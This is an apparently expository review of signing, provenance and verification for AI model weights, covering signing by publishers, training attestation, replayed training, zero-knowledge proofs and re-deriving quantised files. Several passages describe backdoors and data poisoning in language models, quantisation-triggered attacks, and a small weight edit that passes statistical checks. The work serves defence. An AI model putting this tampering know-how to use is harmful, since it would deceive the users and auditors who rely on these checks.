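NVIDIA has the most complete signing record among publishers. It reports that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls itself the first major hub to do so. These models carry a "Signed" badge. To verify one, users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run the open-source program. Users who follow the instructions get the certificate from the catalogue's own service. An attacker who controls that service can therefore replace all three and deceive users who download them together, but not users who saved the certificate earlier.

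Evidence of OMS signing on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, is second-hand. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS specification, describes Kaggle as "actively adopting" it, while a 2026 commentary in SC Media states that Google already uses the same approach for models on Kaggle. Neither source gives the number of signed models. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

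Hugging Face lets developers upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file, but its own signing feature covers Git commits, the individual changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with hubs for Python, Java and container software, and found that it supported only commit signatures. It had no stated policy on signing, whereas Maven Central, the main Java registry, has required signatures since 2005. Hugging Face also did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers could not independently verify signatures in the 128,338 model repositories they examined and had to rely on the "verified" labels on its pages. Users who rely on those labels must trust the hub, which a developer's signature is supposed to make unnecessary.

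These data end in 2023. A more recent survey, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), lists Hugging Face's safeguards as scans for malware, leaked secrets and dangerous pickle files (pickle is a Python format that can run code when a program loads the file). These scans don't establish who made a model.

Signatures only protect users whose software checks them, and there is less evidence about how often that happens. Kliukovkin (2026) writes that publishers have adopted signing but that checking a downloaded model at serving time "remains manual". The SC Media commentary similarly calls verification before loading rare. Both are practitioners' judgements rather than counts, and Kliukovkin has a stake in the claim, having proposed an automatic check for KServe.

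Checking is also harder to count than signing. A keyless signature made through Sigstore's public service normally leaves an entry in its log, Rekor. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's release in 2021, a figure that covers all kinds of software, not just models. A user who verifies a bundle on their own machine leaves no comparable public record, so Rekor's data cannot show how many people check.

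Sigstore's model-validation operator, a Kubernetes add-on that Red Hat also ships in a product, can enforce the signature check. It adds a verification step before a model server starts, and the server does not start if the model has no valid signature. But the operator acts only on deployments that an administrator has labelled for it, so an unlabelled deployment can run an unsigned model. According to Kliukovkin, the operator also checks files that are already on disk and does not account for how KServe downloads models. He proposes making the check part of the download instead.

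### Keyless signing or self-managed keys

The main argument for keyless signing is that developers are bad at looking after keys. A long-lived private key has to be stored somewhere, often on a build server, and anyone who can read it can sign. With Sigstore, developers have no signing key to store between releases. Users also learn that "Alice signed for foo", as PyPI, the Python package registry, puts it, instead of seeing only a key number. The public log gives developers a chance to discover misuse, whereas someone who steals a bare key can sign a model for a single victim without leaving a public trace.

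Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore and found that it eased long-standing problems with key management. Difficulties integrating it with existing systems, privacy concerns and organisational obstacles still held back adoption. The interviewees probably favour Sigstore more than most developers do, because the researchers recruited them through organisers of a cloud-software conference who also helped steer in-toto, and then through personal contacts. The study covers software in general, not model developers specifically.

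The main argument against keyless signing is that it makes the developer dependent on outside services. A developer can sign only while the identity provider, Fulcio and the timestamping or log service are working. Sigstore targets 99.5% availability for the public Rekor log, which would allow about 44 hours of downtime a year. A developer who releases a model every few months can tolerate that, but it is awkward for a pipeline that signs every checkpoint. The developer also has to trust these services, whose security it doesn't control, not to issue certificates in its name to anyone else.

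Clusters without an internet connection can still use keyless verification. Kliukovkin recommends keys or certificates for these clusters, on the grounds that keyless verification has to reach Sigstore's public services. But Sigstore's specification also allows offline verification, because the bundle can carry the timestamp and the evidence from the log. The cluster then needs a current copy of Sigstore's root keys, which an administrator has to bring in and keep up to date.

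Privacy is a stronger objection for companies with unreleased models. A public log entry reveals the signer's identity, the time and a digest, so competitors can see that a company signed something even if they can't tell what. The company can keep the digest private by skipping Rekor and using only a timestamping service, but Fulcio still records the certificate, which names the signer, in its own public log. To hide the signing altogether, the company can run a private Sigstore instance with its own certificate authority and logs, but then no outside observers can check the logs for forged signatures.

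Developers can use different methods for different releases. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with a private key and a certificate, and signs AICR keylessly. Its AICR tools can also sign with a long-lived key in a key-management service and record the signature in Rekor. The developer then controls the key and can still watch for misuse, but again has a long-lived secret to protect.

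## Records of how a model was made

Users need a signed provenance record, as well as a signature on the file, to learn which data, code and earlier models went into a set of weights. A bill of materials is a simpler document that lists a product's components but need not describe how they were combined. For a fine-tuned model, the bill of materials might list a base model and a dataset. The provenance record adds that a particular training run produced the weights from those two inputs.

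### The parts of a record

The in-toto framework, whose format OMS uses for its manifest, also covers provenance. Xygeni's *Attestation format*, a software vendor's documentation, describes its layers: an outer envelope that carries the signature, a statement inside it that identifies the artefact, and a predicate within the statement that holds the claims. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires every statement to have a subject (one or more artefacts with their digests) and a predicate type (an address that identifies the kind of claim).

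Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on its customer-service conversations. Its record could contain the training claims that Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, recommend, plus the digest of the base model:

| Part | Entry for the fine-tuning run |
|---|---|
| Envelope | Signature of the company's training service |
| Subject | The name "support-model" and the digest of the finished checkpoint |
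| Predicate type | Address of the format for training records |
| Predicate: base model | Digest of the weights that the run started from |
| Predicate: data | Version and digest of the conversations, and the rule for sampling them |
| Predicate: code | Exact version of the training scripts and configuration |
| Predicate: environment | Digest of the software image, library versions, type of GPU |
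| Predicate: settings | Optimiser, learning rates, batch size, random seed |
| Predicate: run | Start and end times, checksum of the logs |

Software matches a statement to a file by digest alone, not by name. If the subject has several digests from different hash functions, one match is enough, so a verifier that still accepts SHA-1 gets only SHA-1's security, even if the statement also lists a SHA-256 digest.

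The main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX to record what a user needs to know at release: the model's name, version and digest, its file format, whether it comes with custom code, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs. A company's software can act on these entries automatically, for instance by refusing pickle files. But the entries are only claims, because the formats document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification, as Sharif (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*. Tan and colleagues therefore bundle the bill of materials with the scan reports and Sigstore signatures.

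### Who writes the record

If a training script writes its own record, anyone who can alter the script can also falsify the record. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification grades build systems, which turn source code into finished programs, partly by how well they prevent this. Its *Build* page defines three levels above zero. At Level 1 a record exists, but it may lack a signature and is trivial to forge. At Level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which exposes changes made after the build. At Level 3 the platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from any step that the user defines. A compromised training script therefore could not forge the record of which script ran, though it could still ruin the model.

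Google argued in 2023 that training a model is a build, with the training data as a dependency, and that SLSA therefore needs no special extension for models, though it conceded that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. The existing platforms it recommended suit only training without GPUs or similar accelerators, so the developer of a large model has to turn its own cluster into a build platform. The company then runs the platform that signs its own claims, so Level 3 would make forgery very hard for a rogue employee or an intruder, but not for the company itself.

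Version 1.2 of SLSA added a track for securing source code. Another track, still in draft, would check the build machine against known good values when the machine starts.

### From dataset to release

Records form a chain when the subject of one is an input of the next:

1. The dataset's provider hashes the data into a manifest or hash tree and signs the digest $d$.
2. The trainer verifies the dataset, trains on it, and signs a record with the checkpoint's digest $c$ as its subject. The inputs are $d$, the base model's digest $b$ and the code.
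3. The release team packages the checkpoint and signs a record with the release's digest $r$ as its subject and $c$ as its input.

A user hashes the downloaded release to get $r$, finds the matching record, reads $c$ in it and follows the records back to $d$. Long training runs save many checkpoints and restart from the latest one after a crash. Each checkpoint needs its own record, or an intruder could swap one between the crash and the restart.

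If the record from step 3 is missing, the user can still verify the company's signature on the release and see that checkpoint $c$ came from dataset $d$. But no record connects $r$ to $c$, so the user cannot conclude that the released model learned from $d$. Many chains will instead lack records at the start, because developers of open-weight models often publish little about their training. The company in the example can then document everything it added to the base model, but everything before $b$ stays unknown.

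An unbroken chain of signed records doesn't show that the list of inputs is complete. A trainer who adds a second dataset can sign a record that omits it, and every check will still pass.

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks a model depending on the evidence that comes with it. The gate quarantines models with missing records. Their position paper includes a plan for an evaluation but no results, so nobody yet knows how many harmless models the gate would quarantine or block.

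Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force extends the chain to a model's answers. It defines records for the training data, the weights, an optional quantised version, the deployment and each answer, each referring to the one before. The deployment record binds a new signing key to the digest of the deployed weights. The server signs every answer with that key and can include a hash of the prompt. A customer who receives only text could follow the chain from an answer back to the training data.

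These links depend heavily on the signers' honesty. The weights record contains the hash of the training-data record, which shows that the signer named that corpus but not that the model was trained on it. An operator with the deployment key could also sign answers from a cheaper model. The deployment record has a field for a hardware attestation, which could rule this out, but only if the same hardware ran the model and protected the key. Sharif published this individual draft on 31 March 2026, with an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

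### Which registry delivered the file

A developer's signature is the same wherever a user downloads the model. In *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, McCann (2026) proposes that registries sign too. After the publisher signs a package, the registry checks the signature and the publisher's right to use the package's name, then countersigns with its own key. Users specify in advance which registry is responsible for which names, and their software rejects packages from any other registry.

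McCann addresses dependency confusion, in which an attacker puts a package on a public registry under the name of a company's private package and gives it a higher version number so that the company's software selects it. McCann compared eight package ecosystems and found that none combined mandatory signatures from publishers, a cryptographic identity for the registry, mandatory countersignatures and enforcement by the user's software. NuGet, Microsoft's package system, came closest, but its countersignatures are optional. The comparison did not include a model hub.

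The proposal would help a company that keeps approved models in a private registry. It would not have stopped the attacks in *Model Namespace Reuse*, because Hugging Face accepted the attacker as the new owner of the abandoned name and would have countersigned the upload. The only sign users could have noticed was a change in the publisher's key. McCann's proof that dependency confusion succeeds with probability zero also assumes that nobody can steal the registry's key.

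### Claims backed by a signature or by hardware

The trainer's own signature is the weakest support for a claim about how a model was trained. Signing takes almost no work at any model size, but the signature verifies even if the record is false. If the record is later found to be a lie, the trainer cannot deny having signed it.

Hardware can provide evidence that does not depend on the trainer's word. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, used one on an Intel processor together with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in its confidential mode. To attest a fine-tuning run, their system works as follows:

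1. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software in it.
2. The program hashes the base model and the training examples as it loads them, runs the fine-tuning, and hashes the result.
3. The GPU supplies signed evidence of its own configuration.
4. The hardware signs all these measurements with a key that should never leave it.
5. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, some of them from Intel and NVIDIA.

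Training examples often stay on a disk outside the protected area, so the system hashes each example as it reads it, using an order-independent hash like Sentry's.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The measurements and attestation added at most 2.27% to the running time of the same job in confidential mode, so the figure excludes the overhead of the mode itself. For answering requests rather than training, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link between processor and GPU adds an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

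The tests used a single GPU, and the only model trained in full was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Larger training runs need many GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), encrypting the links between GPUs can extend the protection to several GPUs in one system. For GPUs without a confidential mode, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has a protected processor recompute a random part of the GPU's work.

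Physical attacks are the main weakness. Anyone who extracts an attestation key can sign false attestations. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and the survey notes that manufacturers have given up resistance to them in exchange for speed. These attacks matter more for training claims than for ordinary cloud computing, where the hardware protects a customer from outsiders. With training claims, the trainer is under suspicion and may own the machine. Renting the hardware from a cloud company removes the trainer's physical access, but the verifier then has to trust the cloud company. Someone also needs to have reviewed the measured program, because an attestation of a dishonest training program is just as valid.

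### Replaying the training

An auditor can also repeat part of the training and compare the results. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, has the trainer save checkpoints and the data used between them, so that an auditor can rerun some of the intervals. Even if the trainer is honest, a rerun rarely matches exactly. Computers round after each addition, so $(a + b) + c$ can differ slightly from $a + (b + c)$, and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences. Later attacks exploited this tolerance by constructing training data that appeared to lead from one false checkpoint to the next.

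In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which tests whether a model's checkpoints fit the data that its trainer declared. Shavit separately proposed that AI chips regularly store hashes of the weights, so that inspectors could later demand the matching snapshots and replay the training between them. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues addressed the rounding problem with optimistic verifiable training, which accepts a run unless an auditor's replay contradicts it. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that this method rounds intermediate results so that small errors cannot build up.

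In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue that proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data could miss a backdoor, because a few training examples are enough to plant one. They therefore trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) in a way that lets anyone replay any training step and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of every addition and of the training data, and made every random number depend only on a seed and a position, so that a step gives the same result on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. They published the dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

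Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as much GPU time as optimised PyTorch, the standard training software. That estimate excludes the hashing of every step, which the released model also used. With hashing, their figures give a factor of about 6.7. The model scores lower on benchmarks than comparable models, which they attribute to training on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model.

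Each step processed about 4.7 million tokens, so the run had roughly 85,000 steps. At the original speed, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay one step, so an auditor with one GPU could replay 1,000 random steps in about ten days. If the trainer had slipped undeclared data into 250 steps, this audit would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If all the tampering were in one step, the chance would be just over 1%. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to cover the whole run between them.

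Exact replay also limits the backdoor from the previous section, which Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model's random numbers. If the record gives the seed and an auditor can recompute every random number from it, the trainer can choose only the seed.

Few developers will accept a fivefold cost, so other researchers try to audit ordinary training:

- *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights, and allows for differences that honest hardware would produce. This again gives a cheat some room.
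- Hawkeye takes the opposite approach and reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication is only one part of a training step.
- *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputes blocks of a fine-tuning run. Larger blocks need less hashing during training, but rounding errors grow over the longer recomputation.
- *ReplayAudit* (2026) has the trainer seal a record of the loss and the size of the weight updates, and studies how an auditor can use these to choose which intervals to replay.

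An auditor who replays training normally needs the weights and the data. A developer that keeps either one secret has to either let the auditor work on its premises or find another method.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer first publishes commitments to the weights and data. It then expresses a training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all the equations and are consistent with the commitments. The verifier doesn't need trusted hardware or have to rerun the training step.

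According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is so slow because the equations use whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime, which AI chips are not designed for, and because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters, those values take up about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, so the program has to process one layer at a time.

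*VeriLoRA* (2025) claims the first such proof system for LoRA fine-tuning, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) followed a few months later. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove something different, namely how well a finished model scores on a test. Xia and colleagues collected the reported costs, and warn that differences in hardware and settings prevent a direct comparison:

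| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA training step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA training step | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 s |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of a finished model on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 s, main operations only |

At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours. Pretraining a large model takes far more steps and changes all the weights, so proving every step is not yet practical. Checking a proof is much faster, taking less than 0.2 seconds in Verifiable Fine-Tuning.

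These proofs apply to a version of the model that stores its numbers as integers or with a fixed number of decimal places. A proof covers the released weights only if the proved computation produced them, so if the trainer released weights from ordinary floating-point training and proved a fixed-point version afterwards, the proof would not cover the released weights.

Liang and colleagues avoid proving each training step. The trainer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The computation required does not depend on the length of the training, but the proof gives no information about the training data or method. *ZKPROV* (2025) also leaves out the training computation, and aims to prove only that a model used a particular authenticated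 dataset.

### A true record of poisoned data

A model can have a backdoor even when the record of its training is complete and truthful. For example, an attacker could plant documents that teach the backdoor on websites that a dataset provider later collects. The provider then signs the dataset, and the trainer uses exactly that dataset and signs an accurate record. Both signatures would be valid, and a hardware attestation would confirm that the stated program ran on the stated data. Every replayed training step would match, and a cryptographic proof would verify.

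A more detailed record would not necessarily reveal poisoned training data. Sharif's format has an entry for how the trainer screened for poisoned documents and how many were flagged, but a trainer whose screening missed the attack can truthfully enter zero. According to Sharif, about 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model of any size, though the draft cites no study for this. In the draft's example corpus of 15 million documents, that would be one in 60,000, far too few to find by reading a random sample.

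Once somebody discovers that a dataset was poisoned, a company can search its records for the dataset's digest and find every model trained on it, then every model fine-tuned from those. Google similarly argues that provenance would show which models need retraining after a flaw is found in training software. The search misses any model whose chain of records has a gap between the dataset and the release.

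Outsiders can look for the poisoned documents themselves if the trainer published the whole dataset, as Donaghy and colleagues did. If it published only the root of a hash tree, they have to ask the trainer about each suspect document, and they cannot verify a claim that the document was not in the dataset.

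## Why signatures do not carry over to modified models

A signature on the original files does not protect files made from them. Repacking a model from seven shards into three changes none of its weights, but none of the new shards matches a signed digest. Quantisation rounds nearly every weight but usually changes the answers only slightly. Fine-tuning changes the answers on purpose, and merging combines the weights of several models into a new one. In all these cases the signature check fails, as it would if somebody had planted a backdoor. A server that accepts only one stated digest will also reject an urgent fix from the developer.

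A model's origin can still be verified after a change that loses no information. Sharif's draft hashes the weight tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up each layer) in a fixed order, so the hash stays the same however the tensors are divided among files. The hash leaves out the tokenizer and templates, which need their own digests. For lossless compression, *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, a coalition that sets a standard for signed records about digital content, explains that a signed manifest can list the compressed file as an ingredient, so that users can confirm where the unpacked file came from.

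Quantisation loses information, so nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded ones to check them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore tells producers to sign every model they derive from another, whether by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or any other technique. CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* places signatures that link a model to its predecessors at the second of three maturity levels, above signing each model as a standalone file. How much such a link proves depends on whether anyone can check the conversion.

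### How quantisation rounds the weights

The usual tool for making GGUF files is llama.cpp, an open-source program that also runs them. For its common 4-bit types, it divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short integer code for each weight. When running the model, it multiplies each code by its block's scale to get an approximate weight. With a scale of 0.05, for example, the weights 0.11, −0.32 and 0.27 are stored as the codes 2, −6 and 5, which give approximate weights of 0.10, −0.30 and 0.25.

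The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error. It can give some weights more importance in this search by using a calibration file, which holds statistics from running the model over a sample of text. Liu and Tsai write the whole process as

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

The quantised file $Q$ is made from the full-precision model $W$ and four other inputs. The recipe $\theta$ sets the number format of each tensor, $C$ is the calibration file, and $M$ is the tokenizer, chat template and metadata. The environment $E$ includes the llama.cpp release, the compiler, the processor type and the floating-point settings. A signature on $W$ fixes only one of these five inputs, so it doesn't determine which $Q$ a user should accept.

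### What popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file in each, they checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and the calibration file, and whether the repository recorded the quantiser's version and environment. None of the 198 repositories passed this check.

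The test was partly bound to give this result, because GGUF has no standard field for the llama.cpp version or the environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their repositories. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting.

The source weights and calibration data were easier to find, with both obtainable for 148 repositories (75%). This count is generous because it includes cases where the declared base model's weights are public but the publisher may have quantised a fine-tuned version. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file. For many popular models, the main thing missing is therefore a short description of how the publisher built and ran the quantiser.

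An outsider can also guess the environment and check whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai showed that this works for at least three of the 198 files. They did not try it on all 198, so the true number could be much higher.

### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing in practice, Liu and Tsai tried to re-derive eight files, which means repeating the quantisation and getting exactly the same bits. The files came from four repositories in the sample, all by the publisher bartowski. Each repository had a 4-bit file, an 8-bit file, the full-precision source and the calibration file, and its card named the llama.cpp release. The table shows how many tensors matched on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers:

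| Model | Tensors per file | 4-bit: card alone | 4-bit: with exact recipe | 8-bit: card alone | 8-bit: with exact recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 441 | 341 | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 339 | 170 | Same recipe | 339 | Same recipe |

Only one of the eight files matched when rebuilt from the card's information alone. The label on the 4-bit files, Q4_K_M, names a standard recipe, but for the Qwen3.5 models the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. A verifier can read the actual recipe from the header of the finished file. Seven of the eight files matched bit for bit when rebuilt with that recipe. Liu and Tsai also rebuilt all 23 of the publisher's quantised versions of the smallest model. All of them matched with the exact recipe, but none did with the label alone.

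These tests started from the publisher's own full-precision GGUF file, not the developer's released checkpoint. For one further repository, Liu and Tsai also repeated the conversion from checkpoint to GGUF and reproduced the publisher's file exactly. A verifier could therefore sometimes trace a quantised model back to the developer's weights, but Liu and Tsai tested this conversion only once.

On an Apple computer with an ARM processor, following the recipe with the default build of llama.cpp matched only 193 of the 335 tensors in the smallest 4-bit file. The difference came from the other undisclosed setting, floating-point contraction.

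### Why the processor changes the weights

Computers often calculate $a \times b + c$. They can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or use a single instruction that rounds only at the end. In floating-point contraction, the compiler replaces the separate multiplication and addition with that single instruction.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding after each operation turns this into 5.61 and gives 0.01, while rounding only once, at the end, gives 0.0088. Real computers keep many more digits, so the difference is much smaller, but it can still change which of two almost equally good scales the quantiser picks.

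A slightly different scale can change the codes as well. With a scale of 0.049 instead of 0.05, the codes in the earlier example would be 2, −7 and 6 instead of 2, −6 and 5. In the builds that Liu and Tsai tested, the compiler used contraction by default on ARM but not on x86. The same quantiser therefore wrote different weights on the two machines, although each machine produced the same file on every run.

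Turning contraction off made the three Qwen3.5 4-bit files identical on both machines, which brought the matches on ARM to five of the eight files. Two 8-bit files still differed in one tensor each, because the processors store different codes for all-zero blocks. The model uses the same numbers in both cases, but the bytes differ, and so do the digests. The remaining failure was the 4-bit file of the 7B model, which did not match on x86 either. The older llama.cpp release used for that file adapts the code to the exact processor it is built on, and none of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the publisher's file.

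Turning contraction off appears to have a negligible effect on how well a model predicts text. Liu and Tsai compared two 4-bit versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. The standard error of the difference was 0.005, so the increase was not statistically significant. They tested only one model on one collection of text. In July 2026, a developer proposed making the setting the default in llama.cpp, but the maintainers had not adopted it by September.

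Ordinary software had a similar problem, and more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, now rebuild to the same bytes. Much of the remaining variation comes from details such as timestamps and file paths, which a program can standardise before comparing builds. Standardising such details doesn't work for quantised models, because the differences are in the weights themselves.

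### Why the publisher must supply the calibration file

Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate the smallest model's calibration file, using the same full-precision weights, the text linked from the model card and the stated release. All 186 entries had the right token counts, but none of their importance values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, and turning contraction off did not help.

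When Liu and Tsai quantised the model again with their own calibration file, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. The publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file and commit to its digest so that a verifier can repeat the quantisation. The verifier still has to trust that the publisher did not choose the calibration data to cause harm.

The seven matches show that exact re-derivation is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The files all came from a publisher that discloses more than most. Apart from one IBM Granite model, also quantised by bartowski, the experiments used only Qwen models. Liu and Tsai tested quantisation by llama.cpp on CPUs, not methods that run on GPUs. Their study is a preprint, but they have released their data and tools, so others can repeat it.

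### Why a quantiser's signature is not enough

Letting the quantiser sign the finished file would be much simpler, but the signature would be just as valid on a backdoored file and would not be linked to the developer's signature on the original.

CoSAI relies on reputation to deal with false claims. Users decide whose statements to trust, and trust a signer less if a statement turns out to be false. This gives publishers a reason to be honest, but it depends on someone discovering the false statement, which is difficult with quantised weights unless someone can repeat the conversion.

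The problem mostly disappears if the developer makes and signs the quantised version itself, because the user already trusts the developer for the original. But developers may not want to do this for every version users ask for. Bartowski offers 23 quantised versions of one small model.

A signed derivation record would at least state what the quantiser claims to have done. Sharif's format lists the digests of the source, the quantised file and the quantising program, and each layer's rounding errors. Liu and Tsai point out that the format does not require the calibration file. A verifier with a different processor also can't learn from the program's digest how to build an equivalent program.

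They propose that the quantiser sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the quantisation and publish signed results in a transparency log, which users could consult instead of rebuilding the file themselves. If all honest rebuilds give the same bytes, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false file. An open-source tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs and checks that different machines produce the same output, so the scheme is technically feasible for new files. Publishers still need to adopt it, and somebody needs to run the rebuilds.

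Exact re-derivation may never work for some GPU methods because of the same rounding differences that complicate replayed training. Liu and Tsai suggested hardware attestation of the conversion as a fallback but did not build it. Users would again have to trust the hardware and whoever approved the program.

Neither recomputation nor attestation would help if the source model is malicious. An attacker can prepare a full-precision model whose malicious behaviour stays hidden until somebody quantises it. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) presented the first such attack on GGUF. An honest quantiser produces the harmful file, and anyone who honestly repeats the quantisation gets the same file.

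### Why tolerance leaves room for tampering

If exact matches are hard to achieve, verifiers could accept files that differ only slightly from their own rebuild. Liu and Tsai tested this on the 4-bit Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Contraction changed 0.22% of its weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. An attacker who changes a stored code by one step typically moves the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as far. A verifier can therefore count the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations and reject the file if there are too many.

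The limit is hard to set because some pairs of honest builds differ more than others. In the noisiest pair used to set it, 0.19% of the weights differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations. If the verifier allows for this, an attacker can spread about two million one-step changes through the model without being caught.

An attacker who chooses the weights carefully needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai edited only the row of numbers that represents one word, and kept every change within 0.1 standard deviations. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and none of their statistical tests would have detected it. Sharif's proposal to reject files with unusually large errors in a layer has the same weakness. Exact re-derivation, by contrast, exposes an edit that changes even a single bit.

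### Checking a random sample

A verifier could save work by re-deriving only some blocks of the file and demanding an exact match for each. Suppose the file has $N$ blocks, of which an attacker has altered $m$. One random check misses the altered blocks with probability $1 - m/N$. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent checks finds an altered block is therefore

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

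If the attacker has altered 0.1% of the blocks, a 95% chance of detection requires

$$k \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

Checking 2,995 blocks is enough, whatever the size of the model. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, so the verifier would re-derive only about one in 9,000.

This works well only against widespread tampering. The verifier needs about 800,000 checks if the attacker alters 100 blocks of the 7B model, and has to check 95% of the file if only one block has changed. The edit that changed the answer about "hot" affected one row, which is a few blocks among several million, so 2,995 checks would almost certainly miss it.

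The verifier also needs the right source weights for each block. If the developer signed an ordinary digest of the source, the verifier must download the whole file, about 14 GB for a 7B model, to check even one block. A signed hash tree would let the verifier fetch only the pieces it needs, each with its own inclusion proof. But since a careful attacker needs to change so little, Liu and Tsai recommend re-deriving the whole file wherever possible.

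### Fine-tunes and merges

Quantisation has one correct output once all its inputs and settings are fixed, but outsiders have no such reference for checking a fine-tuned model. The trainer chose new data in order to change the weights, and different examples or a different random seed would produce another equally legitimate model. Even replaying the training exactly would show only that the model results from the trainer's choices.

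With low-rank adaptation, the base model's signature remains valid if the trainer distributes the added weights as a separate file, because the base model's files stay unchanged. The user then needs a second signature for the added weights. If somebody merges the two into one set of weights, the base model's signature does not cover the result.

Merging is closer to quantisation, because a program calculates the new weights from those of the parent models. Anyone with the parents, the exact recipe and any random seed could repeat the calculation, subject to the same rounding problems. But there are countless possible recipes and no single correct one, so a verifier can't know what weights to expect without a record from whoever merged the models. Often even the parents are unknown. Bin Adil and Aamir, who built a tool for tracing models, cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models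 on Hugging Face state no parent.

### Fingerprints instead of digests

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) checks whether models are related by comparing their weights. Such methods take a fingerprint of a model, a set of measurements that should stay similar when somebody modifies it. modelDNA samples weights from the same positions in each model and compares them directly. It also compares how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, and some other statistics. It needs to download only 100 to 300 MB of a 7B model and takes about two minutes.

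Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models with documented parents. It identified all 13 parents correctly and gave no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Those are good results for a small test. The score excludes one quantised model and one with added layers.

Fingerprints can even reveal the recipe of a merge. Most merging methods give roughly a weighted average, so the sample $y$ from the merged model is approximately

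$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

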